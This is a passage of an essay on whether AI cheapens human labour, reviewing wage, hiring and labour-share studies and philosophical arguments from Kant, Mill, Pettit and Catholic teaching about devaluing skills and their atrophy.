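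In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, demanded limits on the use of AI to write scripts. By the union's account, the studios refused and offered annual meetings to discuss technology instead. After a strike of nearly five months, the studios accepted a contract that, as Blix and Glimmer note, prevents them from using AI to replace writers. The studios wanted the option of using AI enough to resist for months, but not enough to keep losing productions.

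### Lower pay without higher output

The strongest version of the critics' case depends on a difference between two meanings of "efficiency". According to A Working Library, a website that discusses Blix and Glimmer's book, workers usually mean getting more done in the same time, while companies usually mean getting the work done for less money. In the passages it quotes, Blix and Glimmer argue that when companies talk about productivity, they also aim to automate the supervision of workers and to reduce wages by enlarging the pool of people who can do a task, through deskilling, outsourcing and moving work abroad.

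A company can therefore profit from AI even if output per hour falls. Suppose a copywriter earns $40 an hour and writes four product descriptions an hour, so each costs $10. With a language model, someone with little training who earns $18 an hour can produce three passable ones, at $6 each. Output per hour falls by a quarter, but the labour cost of each description falls by 40 per cent. If the software costs less than $4 per description, the company saves money. Roughly the same thing happened to the subtitlers, the more experienced of whom found post-editing slower than translating.

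A Working Library treats deskilling as something that happens to a whole community of workers, because even the copywriter who keeps her job suffers when her skill is no longer scarce. Blix and Glimmer apply the same reasoning to the "10x engineer", a programmer who supposedly does the work of ten. They hold that the value such a person adds is the wages the company no longer pays the other nine.

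That last claim is true only if the company wants a fixed amount of software. If it can sell ten times as much, it may keep all ten engineers and grow much larger, and the added value then comes from the extra software. Most firms fall in between. Translation agencies seem nearer the first case and software companies nearer the second, perhaps because companies always have more software they would like to build.

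Defenders of AI can also argue that firms would want it even if wages were fixed by law. A drug company wants new drugs, an online shop wants customers to find what they are looking for, and each would pay for a model that helped. The companies in McKinsey's survey that gained most from AI usually had such aims. As with Babbage's divided jobs, a change that lowers one group's pay may also raise another's, though critics tend to count only the group whose pay falls.

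Still, Blix and Glimmer identify a gap in the reassurance economists often give workers, that technology raises pay in the long run by raising productivity. A tool that only lets lower-paid people do the same work at the same speed, or more slowly, brings much less of that benefit, but companies have just as much reason to buy it.

### People who use AI for themselves

Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard found that by June 2025, 73 per cent of messages to ChatGPT from people on consumer plans had nothing to do with their jobs. If AI existed mainly to cheapen labour, one would expect most of its use to be at work. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that year, and they mostly wanted practical advice, information and help with writing. Some of the messages unrelated to work replaced a paid expert, such as a tutor or a lawyer, but most probably replaced a web search, a question to a friend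 or nothing at all.

Anthropic examined how companies used its models through their own software in 2025 and found that in 77 per cent of conversations they handed over a whole task instead of working on it with the model. Employees didn't necessarily do these tasks before. For example, software can now sort a million customer comments that no one would ever have read. But one would expect this pattern from firms looking for a substitute for staff time.

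Message counts are also a poor guide to who pays. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70 per cent of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers, although only about one user in twenty paid anything. Anthropic earned about four-fifths of its revenue from businesses. A critic can reply that investors do not spend hundreds of billions to give people free help with everyday tasks, and that personal use builds a habit that employers will pay for later. But companies can also make money from non-paying users through advertising, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

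## What has AI done to pay, hiring and bargaining power so far?

Investors who bet that AI will make labour cheaper may be wrong. To find out whether it has made anyone's labour cheaper so far, economists compare what happened to different groups of workers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Most studies sort workers by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or speed up. The most common measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, gives every American occupation a score between 0 and 1. Writers and mathematicians score high, while cooks and drivers score low. If pay or employment changes more in the high-scoring occupations, AI is one possible reason.

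A high score shows only that AI could do the work, not that any employer has used it for that. These comparisons also miss any effect that all workers share. If AI lowered or raised all pay by 3 per cent, exposed workers' pay would not change relative to anyone else's, and the studies would find no effect.

### Pay in exposed jobs

The clearest signs so far that AI cheapens labour come from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026). The paper uses the US government's survey of pay by occupation from 2018 to 2025, for industries that consist largely of office work, such as finance, publishing and consulting. It compares occupations within the same industry and year, so that a bad year for banks would not look like an effect of AI.

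By 2025, hourly pay in jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure to AI had fallen by 4.9 per cent, after inflation, relative to pay in jobs at the 10th. For someone on $40 an hour, that is about $2. Pay in exposed jobs may have risen more slowly, so the fall does not necessarily mean that anybody took a pay cut. The number of jobs did not change detectably.

The government survey covers everyone in a job, including people who agreed their pay years ago. Azar and colleagues therefore also looked at new positions, using data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online CVs and job advertisements. On the same comparison between high and low exposure, starting pay had fallen by 10.8 per cent by mid-2026 and advertised pay by 8.7 per cent. Revelio estimates much of the starting pay with a statistical model, but the advertised figures come directly from the adverts.

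Starting pay fell most for junior positions, by 7.5 per cent on this comparison, against 3.2 per cent for mid-level positions. The fall for senior positions was too small to distinguish from zero. Pay fell for juniors of every age, not only recent graduates, and if anything fell most for those over 40.

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), an earlier version of the study, compared whole firms instead of occupations. Starting pay at exposed firms fell by 6.3 per cent for juniors and 5.9 per cent for mid-level staff, while senior pay held steady or rose. Exposed firms also hired fewer juniors and more mid-level people, and the new mid-level recruits had less education than before. Some firms may therefore have been giving mid-level titles to people they would once have hired as juniors, which would lower mid-level pay even if no skill had lost value. In the 2026 version, however, adjusting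 for new workers' education and experience barely changed the results.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Azar and colleagues reweighted the government data so that occupations with high and low exposure were more alike in other respects, such as how easily people can do the work from home. The average gap since 2023 is 4.6 per cent with the reweighting and a little over 1 per cent without it. The gap in the government data was also wider in 2024, at 6.7 per cent, than in 2025.

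Workers who list AI skills on their online profiles have starting pay 8 to 9 per cent higher than similar colleagues who do not. But starting pay has fallen where more workers list such skills, as one would expect if expertise is well paid only while it is scarce.

### Fewer ways out

Azar and colleagues also studied whether exposed workers have lost bargaining power. An employer has *monopsony power* when it can hold pay down because its workers have few other job options. Researchers can infer this power from how often workers leave and whether better pay persuades them to stay, though they can't observe it directly.

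After ChatGPT appeared, the share of workers highly exposed to AI who left their employer each year fell by 3 percentage points relative to workers with low exposure, a drop of almost a fifth. Nearly all of the fall came from a 29 per cent drop in moves straight to another job. Exposed workers were no more likely to end up out of work for long. Greater job satisfaction seems an unlikely explanation, because their pay was falling behind at the same time.

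Departures also became less sensitive to pay. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, a firm that paid 1 per cent more could expect about 5 per cent fewer departures before ChatGPT's release but only about 3 per cent fewer afterwards, so low pay drove away fewer workers.

Azar and colleagues used a standard formula to turn these numbers into the gap between what an hour of work is worth to a firm and what the firm pays for it. In the most exposed fifth, the gap grew from about 10 to about 17 per cent of the wage. At those rates, a worker whose hour is worth $50 to the firm would see their wage fall from about $45.60 to $42.75 for the same work. Azar and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a measurement, because the formula ignores bargaining, perks and much else that affects pay.

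These results fit the wage bargain between the translator and the agency, in which a machine lowered her pay even though the agency never bought it. They fit one reassuring part of Leduc and Liu's model less well. Threatened workers in the model found jobs more easily, but exposed American workers have become less likely to change jobs.

Part of the change probably has nothing to do with AI. Workers' response to pay weakened by more than a quarter even in the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI, and American firms have both hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022. The most exposed workers are still the most likely to leave over pay, but they have lost part of the advantage they had before ChatGPT, when their alternatives were unusually good. Azar and colleagues add that exposed workers could have fewer alternatives without employers becoming more powerful, if firms wanted less of their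 work or if the workers found it hard to move into other occupations.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found the effect in hiring rather than pay. They used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They saw no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

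Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed in 2022). The shortfall was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

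Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but did not dismiss more of those already in them. This loss is easy to overlook because someone who never gets a first job has not been laid off or had their pay cut.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand whole tasks to the model, and was flat or rising where users mainly work on tasks with it. The researchers suggest that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have to offer, and worse at what people learn through practice.

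This explanation does not fit easily with the earlier study of customer support, in which a tool passed on to beginners what the best agents had learned through practice. Such a tool could make firms want more beginners, but a company whose beginners solve a third more problems an hour may also need fewer of them. Customer service is one of the occupations in which young people's employment has fallen.

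The case that AI caused the shortfall is suggestive at best, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say so themselves. The main objections are these:

- **Education.** Young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. The difference halves, to 9 points, when one allows for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Graduates may have struggled for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may have hurt them precisely because it knows what colleges teach.
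- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began to raise rates in March 2022. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed jobs began to fall after that and before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap hardly changes when they allow for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and that it has kept widening long after rates peaked.
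- **The end of a boom.** Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic and then fell back. By November 2022, however, they had already returned to their position of 2018 and 2019, and since then they have dropped about 17 points below it.
- **The sample.** ADP's records cover mostly larger firms and include too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 per cent in these records, but only about 2 per cent in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, though, the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 per cent.

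So young people have probably become scarcer in exposed office jobs, but the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

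### When output rises faster than pay

The economists Makridis and Johnston report better news about jobs but worse news about who gains. They used records covering over 95 per cent of American employers from 2017 to 2024, and compared the same industry in different states. The oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers in Texas than in Oklahoma, so AI can do more of its work in one state than in the other.

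They found that an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, raised output by roughly 10 per cent by 2024. Employment rose by 3.9 per cent and the total wage bill by 4.8 per cent. Wages make up about 60 per cent of output, so one can work out who received the gain by setting output at 100 to begin with:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | +10% |
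| Wage bill | 60 | 62.9 | +4.8% |
| Left for owners | 40 | 47.1 | +18% |
| Number of workers | 100 | 103.9 | +3.9% |
| Output per worker | 1.00 | 1.06 | +5.9% |
| Pay per worker | 0.600 | 0.605 | +0.9% |

Workers receive 2.9 of the extra 10, or about 29 cents of each added dollar, compared with the 60 cents they would have received at their old share. The labour share falls from 60 to about 57 per cent. Makridis and Johnston describe this as a fall of five percentage points, but by their figures it is about three points, or roughly 5 per cent of the original share.

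On these figures, exposed industries have more jobs and slightly higher pay, which counts against the claim that AI has cheapened their workers' skills. But each worker produces almost 6 per cent more and earns less than 1 per cent more, so employers seem to be keeping most of the extra output.

As in ADP's records, the averages hide differences between kinds of work. Where AI raises productivity only if a person works with it, employment rises by about 4 per cent and pay rises too. Where AI can do tasks alone, employment does not change significantly and the wage bill falls slightly. Employment rises only in states where people change jobs often. If exposed workers now change jobs less, as Azar and colleagues found, they may be losing the main way workers have shared in the gains.

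The calculation leaves out changes in prices, however, because Makridis and Johnston measure real output. If competition had pushed prices in the exposed industries down by 3 per cent relative to other prices, revenue would have grown by only 6.7 per cent, and workers would have received 43 cents of each added dollar. Customers would have received part of the gain that the calculation attributes to owners.

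The timing is also puzzling, because the effects begin in 2021. Makridis and Johnston attribute the early effects to business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but only a limited group of programmers could use Copilot that year. The pandemic was also moving office workers and firms between states, which could have raised output in the same places.

### Why some studies find it in pay and others in hiring

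None of these studies finds that exposed occupations as a whole have lost many jobs. They differ on whether employers have responded to AI by paying less or by hiring fewer people.

When AI reduces the need for workers, either pay or hiring can fall. If a bank needs less work from junior analysts and can lower starting pay, it may hire as many as before and pay each of them less. If its pay scale is fixed, it will hire fewer. Pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the simple parts of a job, the people who remain do harder work and may earn more. If it does the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these two effects on pay may have cancelled out so far, or that pay is slow to adjust.

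The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. ADP's figures cover base pay and leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid office jobs that are highly exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay did grow a little more slowly in exposed jobs, which is consistent with Azar and colleagues' findings.

But the two groups of economists found conflicting results on the starting pay of new recruits. Azar and colleagues found large falls, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and starting pay for young recruits, and slightly faster growth in exposed jobs for older ones. Firm size cannot explain the conflict, because ADP's firms are larger than average and Azar and colleagues found the biggest falls at large firms. Firms that hire fewer juniors may choose better ones, which would keep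 average starting pay up even if each candidate is offered less than they would have been a few years ago. That is only a guess, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

Measures of exposure to AI are uncertain. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that several clerical occupations rank high on how much of the work AI could do but low on how much workers use it. Studies can therefore reach different answers depending on which measure they use. Exposed jobs also differ from others in pandemic hiring, dependence on immigrant workers and the effects of tariffs.

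The best-known study to find no effect is by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who asked workers in Denmark whether they used chatbots and linked the answers to official records. In the version published in 2025, they studied 25,000 workers in eleven occupations and could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent. By 2026, according to SIEPR, they had found that AI was changing how workers spent their time, but still not their employment, hours or earnings.

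Danish institutions may explain part of the difference, since collective agreements cover about 82 per cent of workers there and about 12 per cent in the United States. The design of the study may explain more. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who use chatbots with people in the same occupation who do not. If copywriters' pay fell by 5 per cent because any client could get a draft from a chatbot, copywriters who use chatbots and those who don't would lose the same amount, and the comparison would show no effect. The Danish result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that AI cheapens a whole occupation's skill, but better evidence against the common promise that workers who learn to use AI will earn more.

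### Does AI explain the record low in the labour share?

The critics' claim seems to have come true for the American economy as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) put the labour share at 52.8 per cent, the lowest since its records began in 1947, and *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) put it at 52.7 per cent. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED chart *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the share lower than a year earlier in each of the last five quarters.

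Most of the fall in the labour share of income happened before AI could have caused it. The share fell from roughly 63 per cent in 2000 to roughly 57 per cent by the early 2010s, a decade before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed older kinds of automation, competition from imports, and the growth of very profitable firms that employ few people.

Some of the fall in the labour share reflects how business owners take their income for tax purposes. If the owner of a small consultancy earns $200,000 a year from her own work and takes it all as salary, it counts as labour income. If she pays herself $120,000 and takes the rest as profit, which American law often taxes less, the labour share falls although she does the same work for the same money. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated that the growth of businesses taxed this way accounts for about a third of the fall in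 the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017.

Productivity growth also looks too ordinary for AI to be the main cause. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against a long-run average of 2.2 per cent. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures are erratic and the rise over the whole year was 2.4 per cent. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of older automation, tighter cost control and investment in equipment.

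Inflation played a part in 2026 too. In the second quarter, labour costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 1.2 per cent, while the rest of the price, which covers profits, interest, taxes and the like, rose at 14.8 per cent. Roytburg attributes that quarter's inflation to oil. When oil prices jump, producers' profits rise and everyone's pay buys less, even without AI.

As a rough calculation, if people in exposed office jobs earn a third of all pay, and AI has lowered their pay by 5 per cent without changing output, the labour share would be about 0.9 percentage points lower as a result. That is about as much as it fell in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but less than a tenth of its fall since 2000. AI could therefore account for a good part of the latest decline if the higher estimates of its effect on pay are right.

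Daco sees no natural lower limit to the labour share, and says it could keep falling as long as the gains stay concentrated in a limited number of firms. In past booms, such as railways and the internet, large firms took most of the gains at first. In the 1990s, cheaper software spread through the economy and wages then rose, but there is no guarantee that the same will happen with AI.

### Layoffs and unemployment

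Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, *Fortune* reported in December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals across the economy in a typical month.

The count is probably too high in one way. Brookings notes that chief executives would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit they hired too many people after the pandemic. Even Sam Altman has accused technology companies of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. SIEPR adds that some companies seem to have cut staff to free up money for AI investment, so those workers lost their jobs because of AI, but not because it could do their work.

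The count of announced layoffs also misses jobs that companies cut by not replacing people who leave. Personnel managers say AI has affected their firms mostly in this way and by merging several roles into one. This is consistent with ADP's records on young workers.

Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, *HRD America* reported in December, although payrolls had fallen by 6,000 since October. Dario Amodei had said unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years, a period that has not yet ended. SIEPR found that since 2022 unemployment has risen slightly less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). Unemployment among recent graduates has risen more, by 1.6 points in three years to 5.6 per cent in early 2026.

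Unemployment figures are a poor test of cheapening, however, because someone who does the same work for less money still has a job. Freelancers are also missing from ADP's payroll records and from the government's survey of pay by occupation. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on a large online marketplace. In the months after ChatGPT appeared, those in the occupations it affected most, such as writing and editing, got about 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned about 5 per cent less a month. Freelancers with the best records fared no better.

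## Is it wrong to make human capabilities less valuable?

The freelance writers whose monthly earnings fell by about 5 per cent after ChatGPT appeared could still write as well as before, and only the price of their writing had dropped. The price of an ability can fall a good deal without any loss in the value of the person who has it, though critics of cheapening often confuse the two.

### Price, worth and dignity

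Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A thing has a price if something else of equal value can take its place, and dignity if nothing can. Kant thought that people have dignity because they can act morally, but that skill and diligence at work have only a market price. So even on Kant's view, a machine that makes a skill cheaper does not reduce the dignity of the people who have it.

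An ability also has a worth to its owner, which is different from both. A translator's Czech lets her read Czech novels, talk to her relatives in Brno and think of herself as good at something difficult. This worth can fall even when the price doesn't. In 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, lost four games out of five to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Sponsors kept paying for tournaments between people, but Lee retired three years later and told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy the game. The price can also fall without reducing the worth, as when a subtitler whose rate has halved still enjoys reading novels as much as before.

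### Losing in fair competition

If machines only lower the price of human capabilities, it is hard to say who has done anything wrong. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment, but that mankind is better off if people pursue their aims undeterred by this. He wrote that "society admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this kind of suffering, and that it should intervene only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

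A right to a high price would also be strange. If a translator of Czech had a right to keep her skill scarce, everybody else would have a duty not to learn Czech. Philosophers with very different politics also agree that she doesn't deserve the scarcity. Friedrich Hayek, who defended free markets, argued that the market price of a talent depends on how many others have it and who happens to want it, not on merit. John Rawls, who wanted inequalities to benefit the worst off, thought that nobody deserves their natural gifts.

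People who lose to a machine can never win a rematch, and a critic might call that unfair. It makes their loss greater, but it doesn't mean that the winner competed unfairly. Scribes lost permanently to the printing press, and few people think that Gutenberg cheated them. If a developer obtained its training material by deception, Mill's exception for fraud might apply, but that would be the objection about theft again.

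But Mill's argument is narrower than it looks. He defended competition because he thought it served the general interest, so his defence covers machines only if people in general gain from them. He also called trade a "social act", which society has authority over, and said that the case for free trade rests on different grounds from the case for individual liberty. He thought society could in principle make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs, for example. He also said that conflicts between people's interests often arise from bad social institutions. So on his view the losers have no claim against the winner, but they may still have one on the rest of society.

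### Depending on somebody's goodwill

A fall in the price of labour can leave people at the mercy of others. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power goes unused. He calls this domination, and his standard example is a slave with a kind master.

A good market price for their labour protects workers from domination because it lets them leave. Suppose an agency pays a translator $40 an hour and a rival would pay her $38. If her boss starts demanding unpaid work on Sundays, leaving costs her $2 an hour. If machines then cut the rival's offer to $25, leaving costs her $15 an hour, and the boss can get away with much more. Her pay hasn't changed, and he may be a decent man who never tries, but on Pettit's account she is less free because her treatment now depends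 on his decency.

 

Gheaus and Herzog observe in *The goods of work (other than money!)* that employees usually depend more on their jobs than companies depend on any particular employee. Cheap machines increase this imbalance. In the American jobs most exposed to AI, low pay has driven away fewer workers since ChatGPT's release than it did before, which suggests that bad treatment would also drive away fewer.

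When many competing firms push a price down, though, no single firm decides it, and Pettit does not think that markets dominate people who can take their work elsewhere. People can also be safe from domination when their skills fetch a low price. Unions, laws on dismissal or an income that everyone receives whether or not they work would let a translator leave a bad boss even if nobody else wanted to hire her. Pettit has defended a basic income partly for this reason. His argument is therefore an objection to cheapening people's skills without protecting them, and gives little reason to object to cheapening in itself.

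The protection has to last, or people would just depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners instead of a boss's. Pettit would answer that citizens must be able to contest and control such decisions through the law and elections, a power Brynjolfsson fears they would lose.

### Using people and no longer needing them

Kant also held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, a principle known as the formula of humanity. An agency that hires a translator uses her as a means, but not merely as a means, as long as she agrees for her own reasons and the agency respects her as someone with her own aims.

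Sticker (2026) applies this principle to AI at work in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*. He was responding to the philosophers Aylsworth and Castro, who had argued that students who get ChatGPT to write their humanities essays violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity. Sticker objected that the argument used "humanity" ambiguously and implied, absurdly, that every student ought to specialise in the humanities. He thinks Kant's ban on using other people merely as means matters more here. Aylsworth and Castro (2026) replied to these objections in *Using AI, Using Humanity*.

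Sticker thinks AI may reduce some workers to mere means. He adds that being a means can itself be valuable, because people want to be of use to others, and that AI may threaten this too. The first complaint fits someone who labels violent text for $2 an hour, or who corrects machine drafts at a pace the software sets. It doesn't fit a translator whose agency has dropped her, because nobody is using her. The second complaint fits her better, since nobody needs what she can do. That may hurt badly, but it's hard to see who owes it to her to keep needing help. When a vaccine ends a disease, the doctors who specialised in it have nothing left to treat, but it would be odd for them to feel wronged.

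Catholic teaching on work starts from a similar idea about people and their tools. In the papal encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) distinguished the objective side of work, which includes its products and machinery, from its subjective side, the person who does it, and put the person first. He welcomed technology on condition that the objective side does not "gain the upper hand" and deprive people of their dignity and rights. He also called the priority of labour over capital "a postulate of the order of social morality", and applied it both to economies with private ownership and to those that had radically restricted it.

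The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, warns that AI can deskill workers, subject them to surveillance and confine them to repetitive tasks. Pope Leo XIV quotes this warning in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Shortly after his election in May 2025, he said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII addressed the condition of workers in the first great industrial revolution. He added that AI now poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

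None of this implies that a skill must keep its price. John Paul II held that work has value mainly because a person does it, and that remains true when the going rate falls. By his principle, it would be wrong for an agency to rush its translators to recover the cost of its software, but not obviously wrong for a machine to take over dull work if the people who used to do it lived decently. Someone without religious beliefs can accept that tools exist for people, but the principle doesn't settle which people tools should serve when interests conflict, as when machine subtitles help viewers but harm subtitlers.

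### What a job gives besides pay

Suppose the agency's former translator receives her old salary for life. She has lost no money and, if the payments are secure, no independence. Gheaus and Herzog would say that she may still have lost something important, because they list four goods of work apart from pay: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. A job can provide some of these without the others. A lonely gravedigger may know that her work is necessary but get no recognition for it. Some bankers before the crash of 2008 had excellence, community and recognition, but their work was not useful to society.

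Gheaus and Herzog argue that the distribution of these goods is a matter of justice, because most people have to work and have little time to find them elsewhere. A labour market may therefore be unjust even if it pays everyone properly. By this standard, post-editing is a worse job than translating, even at the same pay. The subtitler still helps viewers, but a pay rate based on very fast work leaves her little chance to do excellent work.

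In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from occupations they knew well. The tasks that AI was more likely to do or speed up scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed tasks scored higher for personal contact and emotional awareness. This counts against the common hope that AI will take the dull tasks and leave the interesting ones. However, the estimates of exposure come from patents, and a writer who drafts faster with AI may enjoy the work as much as before, so the survey is better evidence that these pleasures are at risk than that workers have lost them.

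The argument from the goods of work also depends on people being short of time. Gheaus and Herzog say they have in mind societies without an unconditional income. A translator who no longer had to work but kept a full salary would have all day to join a choir, learn the cello or coach a football team. The philosopher John Danaher, who went through their list of four goods in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has argued that people can find all of them outside paid work.

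Social contribution is the hardest of the four to replace. *Good Work*, a philosophical paper on why people care about contributing, criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating the wish to do something good for others. On this view, most people want self-realisation at work only if they also want part of their lives to be about other people's good. A hobby can provide excellence and friends, but being useful is harder when a machine would meet the need anyway. For example, translating a letter for a neighbour helps them less if their phone can do it in a second.

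Self-respect raises a similar difficulty. Rawls thought its social bases were perhaps the most important thing a just society distributes. The investor Kai-Fu Lee expects people to suffer "a crushing feeling of futility" when machines outperform them at lifelong skills. According to Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, the philosopher Michael Sandel thinks much popular anger comes from working people who see money and prestige go to those who manage money instead of those who produce valuable goods.

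Sandel's complaint about judging people by what they earn is older than AI. Judging people this way already insults cleaners and carers, whose work everyone needs. If it is a mistake, nobody has a reason to respect a translator less when her pay falls. But her relatives, her bank and her former colleagues may still respect her less, and she can't correct that mistake on her own. A society that lets people's pay collapse while still judging them by it does them foreseeable harm.

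### Whose achievement is it?

Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation can open "achievement gaps". Someone achieves something when their own effort and skill play a crucial part in producing a valuable result. If a program writes a legal brief and the lawyer only approves it, the client may get an excellent brief that is hardly the lawyer's achievement. According to Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Knell and Rüther widen the idea to include "striving gaps", since people also lose the effort that led to the result. Daniel Tigard accepts that automation threatens people's achievements but denies that this leaves a gap of the kind Danaher and Nyholm describe.

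Achievement gaps come from how people use machines, not from the price of their skills. A phone can beat the world chess champion, yet winning the title is still a great achievement because the players agree to compete without machines. The same agreement would be wrong in a hospital, where a doctor who insisted on making a worse treatment plan by hand, for the sake of the achievement, would be sacrificing the patient. When work is done for its result, the worker's interest in achieving something has to give way to the needs of the people who depend on that result. The worker's interest carries more weight when the machine is only cheaper, not better.

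### When the skill itself goes

A skill fades if nobody practises it, even though its price can recover. Kant thought that people have a duty not to let their talents rust. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 professionals at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans improved on standard measures. After a few months, though, staff began to say things like "My intuition is rusting." One admitted to approving plans too quickly, and others feared becoming "bystanders in their own practice".

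These are people's own impressions from one organisation, and Ehsan and colleagues had no comparison group. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured skill more directly in a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. When doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of examinations before their centres introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed in the meantime, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

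*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) sorts technologies by what they do to human thinking. It defines AI as any relationship in which a machine seems to do part of people's mental work, so using an abacus counts as AI.

| Relationship | Effect on people's skill | Guest's judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Adds to it | Beneficial | Using an abacus for arithmetic |
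| Replacement | Leaves it alone | Neutral | A calculator for an adult who already knows arithmetic |
| Displacement | Wears it away | Harmful | Electronic computers in place of the people who did NASA's calculations |

The same device can belong in different rows for different people. A calculator is harmless to an accountant but displaces the skill of a child who has not yet learned to add, which is why schools restrict it. Guest's scheme is useful because it focuses on the skill instead of the job, but this also limits it, since a clerk who lost her living to calculators would hardly call the change neutral. Automation can also lead people to learn new skills. Dorothy Vaughan, whom Guest pictures among the people who did NASA's calculations, learned to program the electronic machines and taught her colleagues.

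The loss of a skill can also harm people who never had it. Tilleczek, in *Practice or Product?*, argues that AI degrades the "training milieu", the culture and institutions in which people learn to translate, and leaves aside whether AI can replace translators. Tilleczek thinks this would happen even if developers made AI transparent, fair and clean, because people would still lose the habits and abilities that translating maintains.

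An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a beginner needs five years of simple paid jobs to become an expert, and only one in five gets that far. To replace the twenty experts who retire each year, translation agencies must take on 100 beginners a year. Once a machine can do the simple jobs, each agency saves money by taking on none. The number of experts holds steady for five years while the existing beginners finish training, then falls by twenty a year, until nobody can tell whether the machine's translation of a contract is right. Every agency wants there to be experts, but each would prefer its rivals to train them. The shortfall of young workers in exposed American jobs may be an early sign of this, if AI caused it.

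No single agency wrongs anyone by declining to hire a beginner, but when agencies all do this, they use up the supply of experts they rely on, much as fishing fleets can empty a sea. This is a better reason to worry about cheap skills than the experts' lost income, because the loss also harms their clients and the next generation. It supports public funding for training, like the funding that keeps orchestras going, more than a ban on the machines.

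Some skills also survive without a market. Millions of people play chess, and enthusiasts still learn Latin, but court interpreting probably needs more full-time practice than an enthusiast could manage. If machines became thoroughly reliable at it, losing the skill might matter as little as losing the ability to use logarithm tables. Tilleczek replies that translation helps to maintain people's general ability to think and communicate, which democratic citizens need. This argument is convincing for reading and writing as a whole, but less so for subtitling.

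### What people are able to do and be

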